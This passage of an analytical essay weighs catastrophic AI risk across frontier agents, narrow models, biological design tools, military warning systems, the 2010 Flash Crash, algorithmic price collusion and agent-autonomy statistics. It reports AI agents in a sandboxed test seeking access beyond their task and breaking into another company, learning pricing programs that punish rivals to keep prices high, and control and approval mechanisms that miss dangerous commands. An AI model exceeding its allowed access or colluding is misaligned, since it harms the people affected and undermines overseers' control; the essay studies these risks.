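The incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Nobody died, the damage was limited, and the tests were designed to bring out attacking skills. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour, and Anthropic says those on its public models would have blocked it. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies that made the mistakes.

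A rough way to use the evidence is to split the one-in-ten-thousand figure into parts. Suppose a frontier system has a 1% chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, a 10% chance of getting past its controls if it tries, and a 10% chance that nobody then stops it, which multiply to one in ten thousand. Someone who concludes from the incidents that controls fail half the time would raise the middle figure to 50%. Each system's risk would then be five in ten thousand a year, and the combined risk from ten systems would be about one in 200. The incidents are weaker evidence about the 1%, because trying to pass a test is very different from trying to kill millions of people.

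The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that agents at the time could not operate by themselves long enough for a loss of control. They tended to fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress. The July agents kept a joint project going for days, partly because new agents took over work from earlier ones. This wasn't a loss of control in the report's sense, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. But their persistence weakens one of the reasons for thinking that a loss of control is distant.

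The incidents are also a problem for Drexler's idea that bounded tasks make services safe. Each OpenAI agent had the narrow, finite task of attacking a particular piece of software inside the sandbox, but some couldn't finish it and went looking for more access. Drexler could fairly reply that his services have bounded resources as well as bounded tasks, and that OpenAI failed to enforce the limit on resources. But that would mean a service's safety depends on its controls as well as its task.

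The number of frontier systems may also be the wrong thing to count. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43. Anthropic said four of the six affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the runs weren't fully independent. Still, two systems with identical abilities could carry very different risks if one ran a thousand times as often, and the calculation with ten frontier systems leaves this out.

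### Why similar reports from narrow models are missing

No developer has reported a narrow model breaking into another company, mainly because most narrow models can't. A model that takes in payment details and returns a score has no way to send a message, whether or not anyone has looked at its records.

But narrow models can fail in other ways, and people are much less likely to hear about it. Anthropic found its incidents, the earliest from April, only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If companies that keep full transcripts of their agents' actions can miss such incidents, a series of bad credit scores at a small lender could easily go unnoticed.

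For example, hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for about four years before outside researchers reported how poorly it worked. Failures of this kind tend to appear in medical journals rather than on the news, and nobody would describe this one as an AI system escaping its controls.

Public counts of incidents can't correct for this. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a committee of Chinese and international experts, the OECD's incident monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The OECD collects these from media reports, so the counts depend on what journalists find interesting. The committee warns that growth in the records doesn't equal growth in actual incidents. The committee also assessed 24 countries and found that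 fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Suppose 1% of serious narrow-model failures become public. If there were fifty in a year, the chance that none became public would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A lack of public reports is therefore compatible with many serious failures. It is much better evidence that no catastrophe has happened, because nobody would overlook millions of deaths, although they might not trace the deaths to a model. The unreported failures are mostly near misses, which researchers need to estimate the chance of something worse.

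### Biological design tools

The hardest cases for the concentration argument are narrow models that help with one very dangerous task. For example, some models trained on biological data can identify, classify or design proteins and other molecules. They are valuable for medicine, and some could also help someone cause harm. Such a tool has no plans and is skilled in only one area, but a person can supply the plans and the other skills.

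The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses these tools even though its subject is general-purpose AI. It cites a 2025 study by Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the leading tools were both fully open source and had high potential for misuse. Another study in the report found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Meanwhile, several developers of general models released new ones in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

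These percentages describe what the tools might make easier, and nobody has turned them into a yearly chance of catastrophe. Designs that look good on a computer often fail in the laboratory, and the physical obstacles to making a weapon remain. Laws and treaties restrict the experiments researchers would need to measure the danger. Most assessments also look at one tool at a time, though a real project would use several.

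Even so, the tools don't each need to be very dangerous to add much to the total risk. If fifty of them each had a one-in-100,000 yearly risk, together they would add half as much risk as the ten frontier systems, although they made up only 0.005% of the million narrow models. The total number of narrow models would still not matter, because somebody who wanted to reduce the risk would look for those fifty and ignore the other 999,950, including nearly all of the models that banks and advertisers use.

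General agents complicate this, because they can operate specialised tools for people who lack the training. Developers are already adding chat interfaces to biological design software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use. Suppose a tool's yearly risk is one in 100,000 when only experts can work it, and one in 20,000 when an agent can help anyone. The extra four in 100,000 depends on both the agent and the tool. Attributing it all to the agent would support the concentration argument, but restricting the tool would remove it just as well.

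Today's thresholds are badly suited to such tools. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used about 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10²³ operations instead of the general 10²⁶. ESM3 used about ten times the lower figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

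The World Internet Conference's committee defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents and robots built on them, and sets no threshold for computing or parameters. It also states that the level of risk depends on specialised abilities, tools and the way people connect systems, as well as on size. A leading protein model could count as frontier AI under this definition, but not under the EU's or California's.

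The wider definition makes it easier to defend the claim that catastrophic risk comes from frontier systems, but partly because it changes what the claim means. If every specialised model with dangerous abilities counts as frontier, the remaining narrow models are harmless almost by definition. The wider definition is also less clear in practice. The committee adds that frontier AI typically has a foundation model at its core, with strong abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a protein model may not fit that description. A regulator can check a count of operations, but would need experts to decide which specialised abilities are dangerous.

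### Military warning and targeting

Military systems are the other likely exception. A warning system that detects missile launches has a narrow task, much like a fraud model, but the decision that depends on it could kill millions. The reports and laws on frontier AI barely cover military systems. The World Internet Conference's committee acknowledges that military uses bring serious risks but leaves them out of its report, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

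The best-known nuclear near miss involved no machine learning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. A modern detection model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but officers could also be more inclined to believe it.

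Suppose a warning model produces one serious false alarm a year. Officers fail to catch such an alarm one time in 1,000, and leaders respond to an uncaught alarm with a nuclear strike one time in 100. The yearly risk is then one in 100,000, ten times the risk from all million narrow models in the earlier sum. If alarms skipped the officers and went straight to leaders who had only minutes to decide, the risk would rise to one in 100, about ten times the risk from the ten frontier systems.

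In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a person can make that decision and still depend on a narrow model for almost everything they know about a suspected attack, so the agreement doesn't deal with false alarms.

Targeting models usually do harm on a smaller scale. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses them to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. A wrong identification could kill dozens of people, which would be terrible but not a catastrophe in Chin's sense unless it started a larger war. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer who spends an hour on each target and one who approves a list of eighty in twenty minutes could both meet that standard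 while using the same model.

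## Harm from many narrow optimisers acting on one another

Adding up the yearly risk of each narrow model leaves out any harm from how the models affect each other, known in finance as systemic risk. A pricing program or trading algorithm can do exactly what its owner wants and still cause damage, because it changes the prices that other programs respond to.

### How programs that work can do harm together

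In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking more than $1 million each for an out-of-print book about flies. Each day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. Together, these rules raised both prices by roughly 27% a day. Starting from $50, the more expensive copy would take 55 days to reach its $23.7 million peak. Neither seller could have found this feedback by testing only their own program.

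Programs can also do harm by responding in the same way to the same signal. Suppose 100 investment funds each have a program that sells shares once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each fund's sale pushes the price down by another 0.1%. If one fund sells after a fall of 0.2%, another after 0.4% and so on, bad news that lowers the price by 1% sets off five sales. Those sales set off four more, and the fall stops at 1.9%. If all 100 funds sell after a fall of 1%, the same news sets off all 100 sales and the price falls by 11%.

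Speed makes both problems harder to stop. The Amazon prices changed only once a day, yet they rose for weeks before anyone corrected them. Trading programs can respond in thousandths of a second. The programs may also share a component, such as a data feed or a model that labelled their training examples, in which case a single flaw can affect them all.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case, the flash crash of May 6, 2010, combined feedback, similar responses and speed. The main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which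 describes events almost second by second.

Investors were nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. Much of the trouble was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

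| Time | What happened | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm started selling | High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up | E-mini fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold | E-mini fell another 1.7% |
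| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds | E-mini steadied, then began to recover |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms' programs stopped trading individual shares | Some shares sold for a penny, others for $100,000 |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finished selling | E-mini was rising quickly |

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little for long, passed the same contracts back and forth. This raised trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass those contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived. This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000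 contracts, using people and several algorithms that considered price and time.

Even so, the size of the sale alone can't explain the crash. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while the price was rising. By then other traders wanted to buy again, whereas at the lowest point there were buy orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

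Trouble spread from the E-mini to individual shares partly because many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for problems. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but many stopped at once and left almost no buyers. Some orders to sell at any price then traded against stub quotes, absurd prices that firms post only because the rules require them to quote something.

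*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. Based on how more than 15,000 accounts traded, it classes 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 in the large sale that day. The relationship between price changes and what they bought or sold was also much the same during the fall as on the previous days. This suggests that high-frequency traders didn't malfunction but behaved as usual, which wasn't enough to absorb the selling.

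The researchers had only about 800 seconds of data from the fall, so they could have missed a modest change in behaviour. The regulators also based part of their account on an early version of the paper, so the two sources are not fully independent. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of others. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

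The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points but ended the day only 348 down. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled those trades but let the others stand. An investor whose $10,000 of shares sold automatically at 65% below the earlier price got them back, while one whose shares sold at 55% below lost $5,500.

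### The curbs that followed

Within about two weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. In June 2010 it approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price changed by 10% within five minutes, and in September it extended the rule to about a thousand of the largest companies and some funds. The existing market-wide pauses had not taken effect on May 6. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the single-share pauses with a system that also blocks trades outside a moving price band.

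Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the Flash Crash as an example of how regulators can respond when automation reaches high-stakes work. The response was quick and sensible, and US shares have not had another crash quite like it. But the new rules, which pause trading when a price moves too sharply, also interacted with trading programs. On August 24, 2015, they triggered more than 1,200 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders then struggled to value the funds because some of the shares in them weren't trading either.

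The five-second pause worked in 2010 partly because every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, which could stop all the programs at once. Nobody can do the same for the fraud models used by a country's banks or the pricing software used by its shops.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Interaction can also do damage without any sudden event. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program's only input was the prices all the firms had charged in the previous round. For each combination of previous prices, it kept a table of the expected profit from each price it might charge next. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there were 225 combinations and so 3,375 entries in the table. The programs picked prices at random at first, updated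 their tables after every round, and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest expected profit.

The main result is an index of profit gain:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what firms earn when each sets its best price for a single round, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if they set prices together. The gain is how far profit rises from the competitive level towards the monopoly level, as a percentage. If competitive profit is $100, monopoly profit is $200 and the firms earn $185, the gain is 85%. In the simulations, two identical firms had an average gain of 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

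| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, with large random swings in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| A firm that keeps entering and leaving | Under 60% |

The programs kept prices up by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price from 1.78, the other cut its own price by about 13% in the next round. Both prices then went back up. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3–4% on average. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

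These are simulations of small, simplified markets, and the programs learned very slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals might behave differently from the real ones.

Evidence from real markets is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. Stations that expected higher profits might have been more likely to buy the software, so they used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to separate its effect from other causes.

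Margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. A 2020 working paper by Assad reports increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds 2.24 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank.

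If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, but they didn't. This suggests that the software weakened competition, although the study doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or just responded to each other so quickly that cutting prices no longer won any customers.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result in simulated financial markets. Trading programs that learned by trial and error earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication. When there was little random trading by others, the programs punished rivals who traded too aggressively. With more random trading, the extra profits came from a shared learning bias instead. A program that loses money on an aggressive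 trade through bad luck may stop trying such trades, and if all the programs do this, they all trade too cautiously, which is profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity", and a regulator who looked only for clever strategies would miss it.

### One labeller, many models

Trading programs can share a bias because they learn in the same way. Narrow models can also inherit a shared bias from a general model, for example if a bank uses an agent to build its specialist models or a language model to label their training data.

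Ten banks with separate fraud models can still fail together, much as if they all used one general model. Suppose all ten train their models on past payments that the same language model has labelled as honest or fraudulent. The language model has a 5% chance of mislabelling payments from a new scam, and then every bank's model misses it. Each bank's model also has an independent 5% chance of missing the scam. The chance that a given bank misses it is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

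If the ten banks failed independently at that rate, the chance that all of them missed the scam would be about one in 13 billion. With the shared labeller it is slightly over 5%. An inspector who tested the banks one at a time would measure 9.75% in both cases. To see the difference, the inspector would have to compare the banks' mistakes or ask who labelled the data.

Using language models from different companies would help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

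Some flaws can pass between models through data without a person who checks it noticing. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a quirk, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers became fond of owls too. This worked only when both started from the same underlying model, so it is a risk for small language models that developers make from one large one. A fraud model built from decision trees and trained on another model's labels would learn that model's labelling errors but probably not its hidden quirks.

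### Whether general agents make it worse

General agents can reach the same results as Calvano's programs without 850,000 rounds of training, so the most reassuring limitation of the earlier simulations does not apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a similar simulated market with language models setting the prices. Within a few hundred rounds the models were charging more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. A shop owner who tells an agent to "focus on long-run profit" may therefore be raising prices without knowing it.

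Agents that buy things have shared weaknesses too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made replying quickly worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would compete on speed, leaving people less time to notice a problem.

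Unlike narrow programs, general agents can also make plans together, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The programs in the Flash Crash affected each other only through prices and orders, all of which the exchange recorded. A regulator would find it much harder to reconstruct an event in which the programs had also exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

Unlike simple algorithms, general agents might recognise an absurd situation. The fund company's algorithm kept selling into a collapsing market because its rule ignored prices. A general agent with the same job could have noticed the problem and waited. But if thousands of agents running on the same model all waited at once, there would again be no buyers. General agents would probably cause fewer crude accidents than fixed rules, but more collusion and more simultaneous failures.

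### Whether any of this reaches catastrophe

The financial crisis of 2008 came closer to Chin's threshold for a catastrophe than the Flash Crash or the German petrol prices did, though it still fell well short. Credit-rating agencies had used models that badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail at the same time, and investors around the world relied on the same few agencies. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Millions of people lost jobs or homes, and no exchange could cancel the trades. The models were only one cause, alongside heavy borrowing, careless lending and agencies that earned fees from the companies they rated, but the crisis shows that shared narrow models can contribute to far more harm than the Flash Crash caused.

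The number of narrow models is a poor guide to this kind of risk. A million models can form about 500 billion pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk would be about one in 2,000, half the earlier illustrative figure for frontier systems. But a bank's fraud model in Portugal has no effect on a defect detector in Japan. If each model affected only ten others, there would be five million pairs and a total risk of one in 200 million. The risk depends on how the models are connected and what the connected models control.

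The most direct route to catastrophe is probably military. Suppose two rival countries each use narrow models to estimate whether the other is about to attack. One model raises a false alarm, and that country puts its forces on alert. The other country's model correctly detects the alert and treats it as a sign of attack, so that country goes on alert too. This seems to confirm the original alarm. Both models could be accurate about the movements they observe. Traders in 2010 had a pause in trading and a good idea of what most shares were worth, but officers in this situation might have neither a pause nor a reliable way to judge the threat.

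In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a sudden takeover by an advanced system with a catastrophe that builds up slowly from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. Each harm could be survivable alone, but together they could weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no system is trying to seize power. Companies that don't need workers could also lobby for laws that suit them, making it harder for people who have lost economic influence to keep their political influence.

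The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) had described a similar scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies automate their management one after another and trade increasingly with each other, until people can no longer follow or stop what the network does. The network eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. Replacing any one company would change little, because competition would push its successor to behave the same way.

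These scenarios involve interacting systems, but mostly not narrow ones. Critch's companies need software that can manage a business, which an ad ranker can't do. The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* needs AI that can do most human work, and a fraud model doesn't make a government independent of its taxpayers. Today's many narrow models could contribute in small ways, for example by influencing what people read. They would matter much more as tools for general systems that had replaced the people in charge.

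The main reply is that the recorded harms were limited and people could reverse them. Prices recovered within about half an hour of the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and new rules followed within weeks. German drivers are paying slightly more for petrol, and a competition authority could investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion supports this reply, since people have more time to notice and correct slow changes. Most warnings about accumulating harm also rely on scenarios rather than recorded cases.

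But a quick recovery from sudden harm is weak evidence about gradual harm. The rules introduced after the Flash Crash apply when a price changes by 10% within five minutes, so they would never apply to a stock that fell by 1% a month, although it would lose 70% of its value in ten years. Someone also has to want the harm reversed. In 2010 almost everyone, including the firms whose programs had stopped trading, wanted prices to return to normal. Petrol stations that earn 28% more have no reason to undo the change, so drivers depend on the competition authority, which collects prices from nearly every station in Germany. It can act against the stations because it doesn't rely on them for its budget. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that got most of its money from AI-run companies would find it much harder to act against them.

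## Which facts about deployment would change a safety conclusion

The number of narrow models is weak evidence about the form of advanced AI, because we should expect a high number under both the services picture and the unified-agent picture. A fact about deployment is more informative if its expected value differs between the two pictures and someone can measure it accurately.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 40% confident in the services picture. They might give a probability of 0.5 that people will still decide the order of the steps in most systems running the most capable models in 2030 if that picture is right, and 0.1 if the unified-agent picture is right. If people do still decide the order, the likelihood ratio is 5 and confidence in the services picture rises to about 77%, whereas the survival of narrow models raised it only to 43%. If agents mostly choose their own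 steps by then, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and confidence falls to about 27%.

Poor measurement weakens the effect. If a survey gets the answer wrong one time in five, the probability that it will find people still deciding is 0.50 under the services picture and 0.26 under its rival. The ratio drops to 1.9, and that finding raises confidence in the services picture only to 56%. This matters because most of the available measurements come from small samples or from companies that sell agents.

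Deployment facts also bear separately on how likely unified agents are and on where regulators and companies should direct their oversight now. If the bank lets its general agent freeze accounts without asking anyone, it should watch that agent more closely. But neither picture becomes much more likely, because Drexler also expects people to automate fast, bounded decisions like freezing an account.

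### What developers sell and what customers run

If the services picture is right, we would expect developers to sell their most capable models mainly as components for bounded tasks, but if the unified-agent picture is right, we would expect them to sell agents that take a broad goal and work on it for a long time.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with access to tools, five operate a browser or computer, and thirteen are platforms businesses use to automate their work. Twenty-four of the 30 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

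The index can't show what share of AI products such agents make up, because it lists only agents that can do general tasks. It leaves out agents that only write code or analyse legal documents, and anything a company uses only internally. Its test for complex goals was also modest: it gives "make money" as an example of a high-level objective, but an agent needed to manage only three tool uses without step-by-step instructions.

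Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as a model that people can leave working on large tasks for hours. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner. The figures also predate the models now on sale.

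Many customers confine a capable model to a narrow role. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had put agents into use or were piloting them. Seventeen teams used closed commercial models, but 16 of the 20 kept their agents to a predefined workflow. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It can choose how to proceed only within each step.

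The same models are sold as agents and used as parts of fixed procedures. Long runs are weak evidence for the unified-agent picture, because a coding job that takes six hours still has an end. The evidence would be stronger if many customers gave one system a budget and told it to run their business indefinitely.

### Authority without approval

Drexler, Branwen and Ngo all expect software to gain authority over routine decisions. Drexler expects people to keep authority over large decisions, while Branwen and Ngo expect competition to erode human approval of those too.

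In 2025 most agents in use had little autonomy. Of 60 systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Anthropic looked at about a million tool calls (an agent's requests to use a piece of software) from customers who build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any human review that happened later in a customer's own systems.

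People give AI agents more autonomy as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every action to watching and stepping in. But on its customers' most complex tasks, people were involved in only 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% on the simplest.

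These figures are already out of date in one respect. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would by default stop asking people to approve each action. Instead, a classifier model now checks whether actions are safe or risky. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In late October Anthropic said it would extend the arrangement to most of its apps.

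The old approvals appear to have done little. Users accepted 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with the permission checks switched off. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty requests.

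The rates may be wrong, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers, who were not working on their own code, had less reason to be careful. Even if the rates are right, the classifier makes longer runs easier. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so the classifier would let through more in total if it led agents to attempt more than about eight times as many dangerous commands.

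The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. This fits Drexler's view that people can keep control of larger, slower decisions, though a user may reject a plan only because they want different code. The share of tool calls with human involvement mixes trivial approvals with important ones, so a better test of the two pictures would be to track how often people reject an agent's plans, budgets and choices of goal, and whether firms keep asking for their approval.

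### Who decides when models work together

The bank would count 201 narrow models whether its staff or its agent controlled them. In the services picture, people or a narrow matching program decide which model to use and who may change it, while in the unified-agent picture a general agent gradually takes over those decisions.

Counting the tools made for AI agents can be misleading, because some kinds are downloaded far more than others. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. About 86% were for a narrow purpose, such as sending cryptocurrency through one company's service. The rest let an agent do something general, such as controlling a web browser or running any code. By the end of the period, these general tools accounted for half of all downloads,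 up from 41%. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing information, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%.

A download is an installation, so it doesn't show whether or how often an agent used the tool. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the packages the tools came in, and 90% of those downloads were for software and IT work. A language model sorted the tools into narrow and general, and people who checked its labels agreed 72% of the time. The trend toward general tools is probably real, but the exact shares are uncertain.

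The interviews by Pan and colleagues give better evidence of who decides what an agent does. People had fixed the workflow in 16 of 20 cases, and only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a closed test environment. The researchers started from their own professional contacts, so the 20 teams were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share with fixed workflows could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

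The survey also found that 59% of systems combined several models. Only 22 respondents answered that question, so this is about 13 systems. Some teams combined models because they kept the old version of their main model running next to the new one to avoid breaking their software. A system with five models could therefore have people, a general agent or nobody in particular coordinating them.

The use of fixed workflows in 2025 is only slight evidence for the services picture. Teams said they limited their agents because the agents weren't reliable enough, and someone who expects unified agents would also expect unreliability at this stage. If we assign fixed workflows an illustrative probability of 0.8 under the services picture and 0.6 under the unified-agent picture, the finding raises confidence in the services picture from 40% to 47%. The evidence would be much stronger if agents had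 become reliable by 2030 and people still chose to fix the steps.

### Where new projects go

New projects are better evidence than installed models because firms replace old models slowly. Under the services picture, new work should stay divided among narrow models, general models with bounded tasks and some agents. Under the unified-agent picture, agents should take a growing share of new work and absorb jobs that used to have their own models.

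No public survey reports this share. The best substitute is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), in which 40% of large firms were scaling up agents. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, but the 40% is based on 595 respondents, so chance alone could move it by about four points either way.

Each firm counts once in the survey, however many agents it has. Suppose every large firm started 50 AI projects this year, and only the 40% that are scaling agents had any agent projects. Agents would make up 0.8% of all new projects if each of those firms had one agent project, and 32% if each had 40. The survey result would be 40% in both cases.

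The breakdown by department is more useful. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Across all firms, 47% were scaling chatbots and about 20% were scaling agents, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. These numbers help a regulator choose which departments to examine first. They are much weaker evidence of whether unified agents are coming, because McKinsey defines an agent as a system based on a foundation model that acts in the real world, and that definition probably covers many of the fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found.

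### One agent against several components

Drexler and his critics disagree most directly about whether several bounded components can do a long job as well as one integrated agent. If they can, at about the same cost, there is little reason to build the integrated agent. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo doubts that they can.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team of agents. They gave each arrangement the same tools and prompts and a similar amount of computing, and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task. The results depended heavily on the task:

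- On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63, because its members could look through news and company filings in parallel.
- On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent their effort on messages about steps that one agent could simply carry out.

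Across all the tasks, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. This resembles Shah's argument that assembled systems do the hardest jobs until integrated ones catch up. As models improve, single agents will pass 45% on more jobs, but people will also attempt harder ones.

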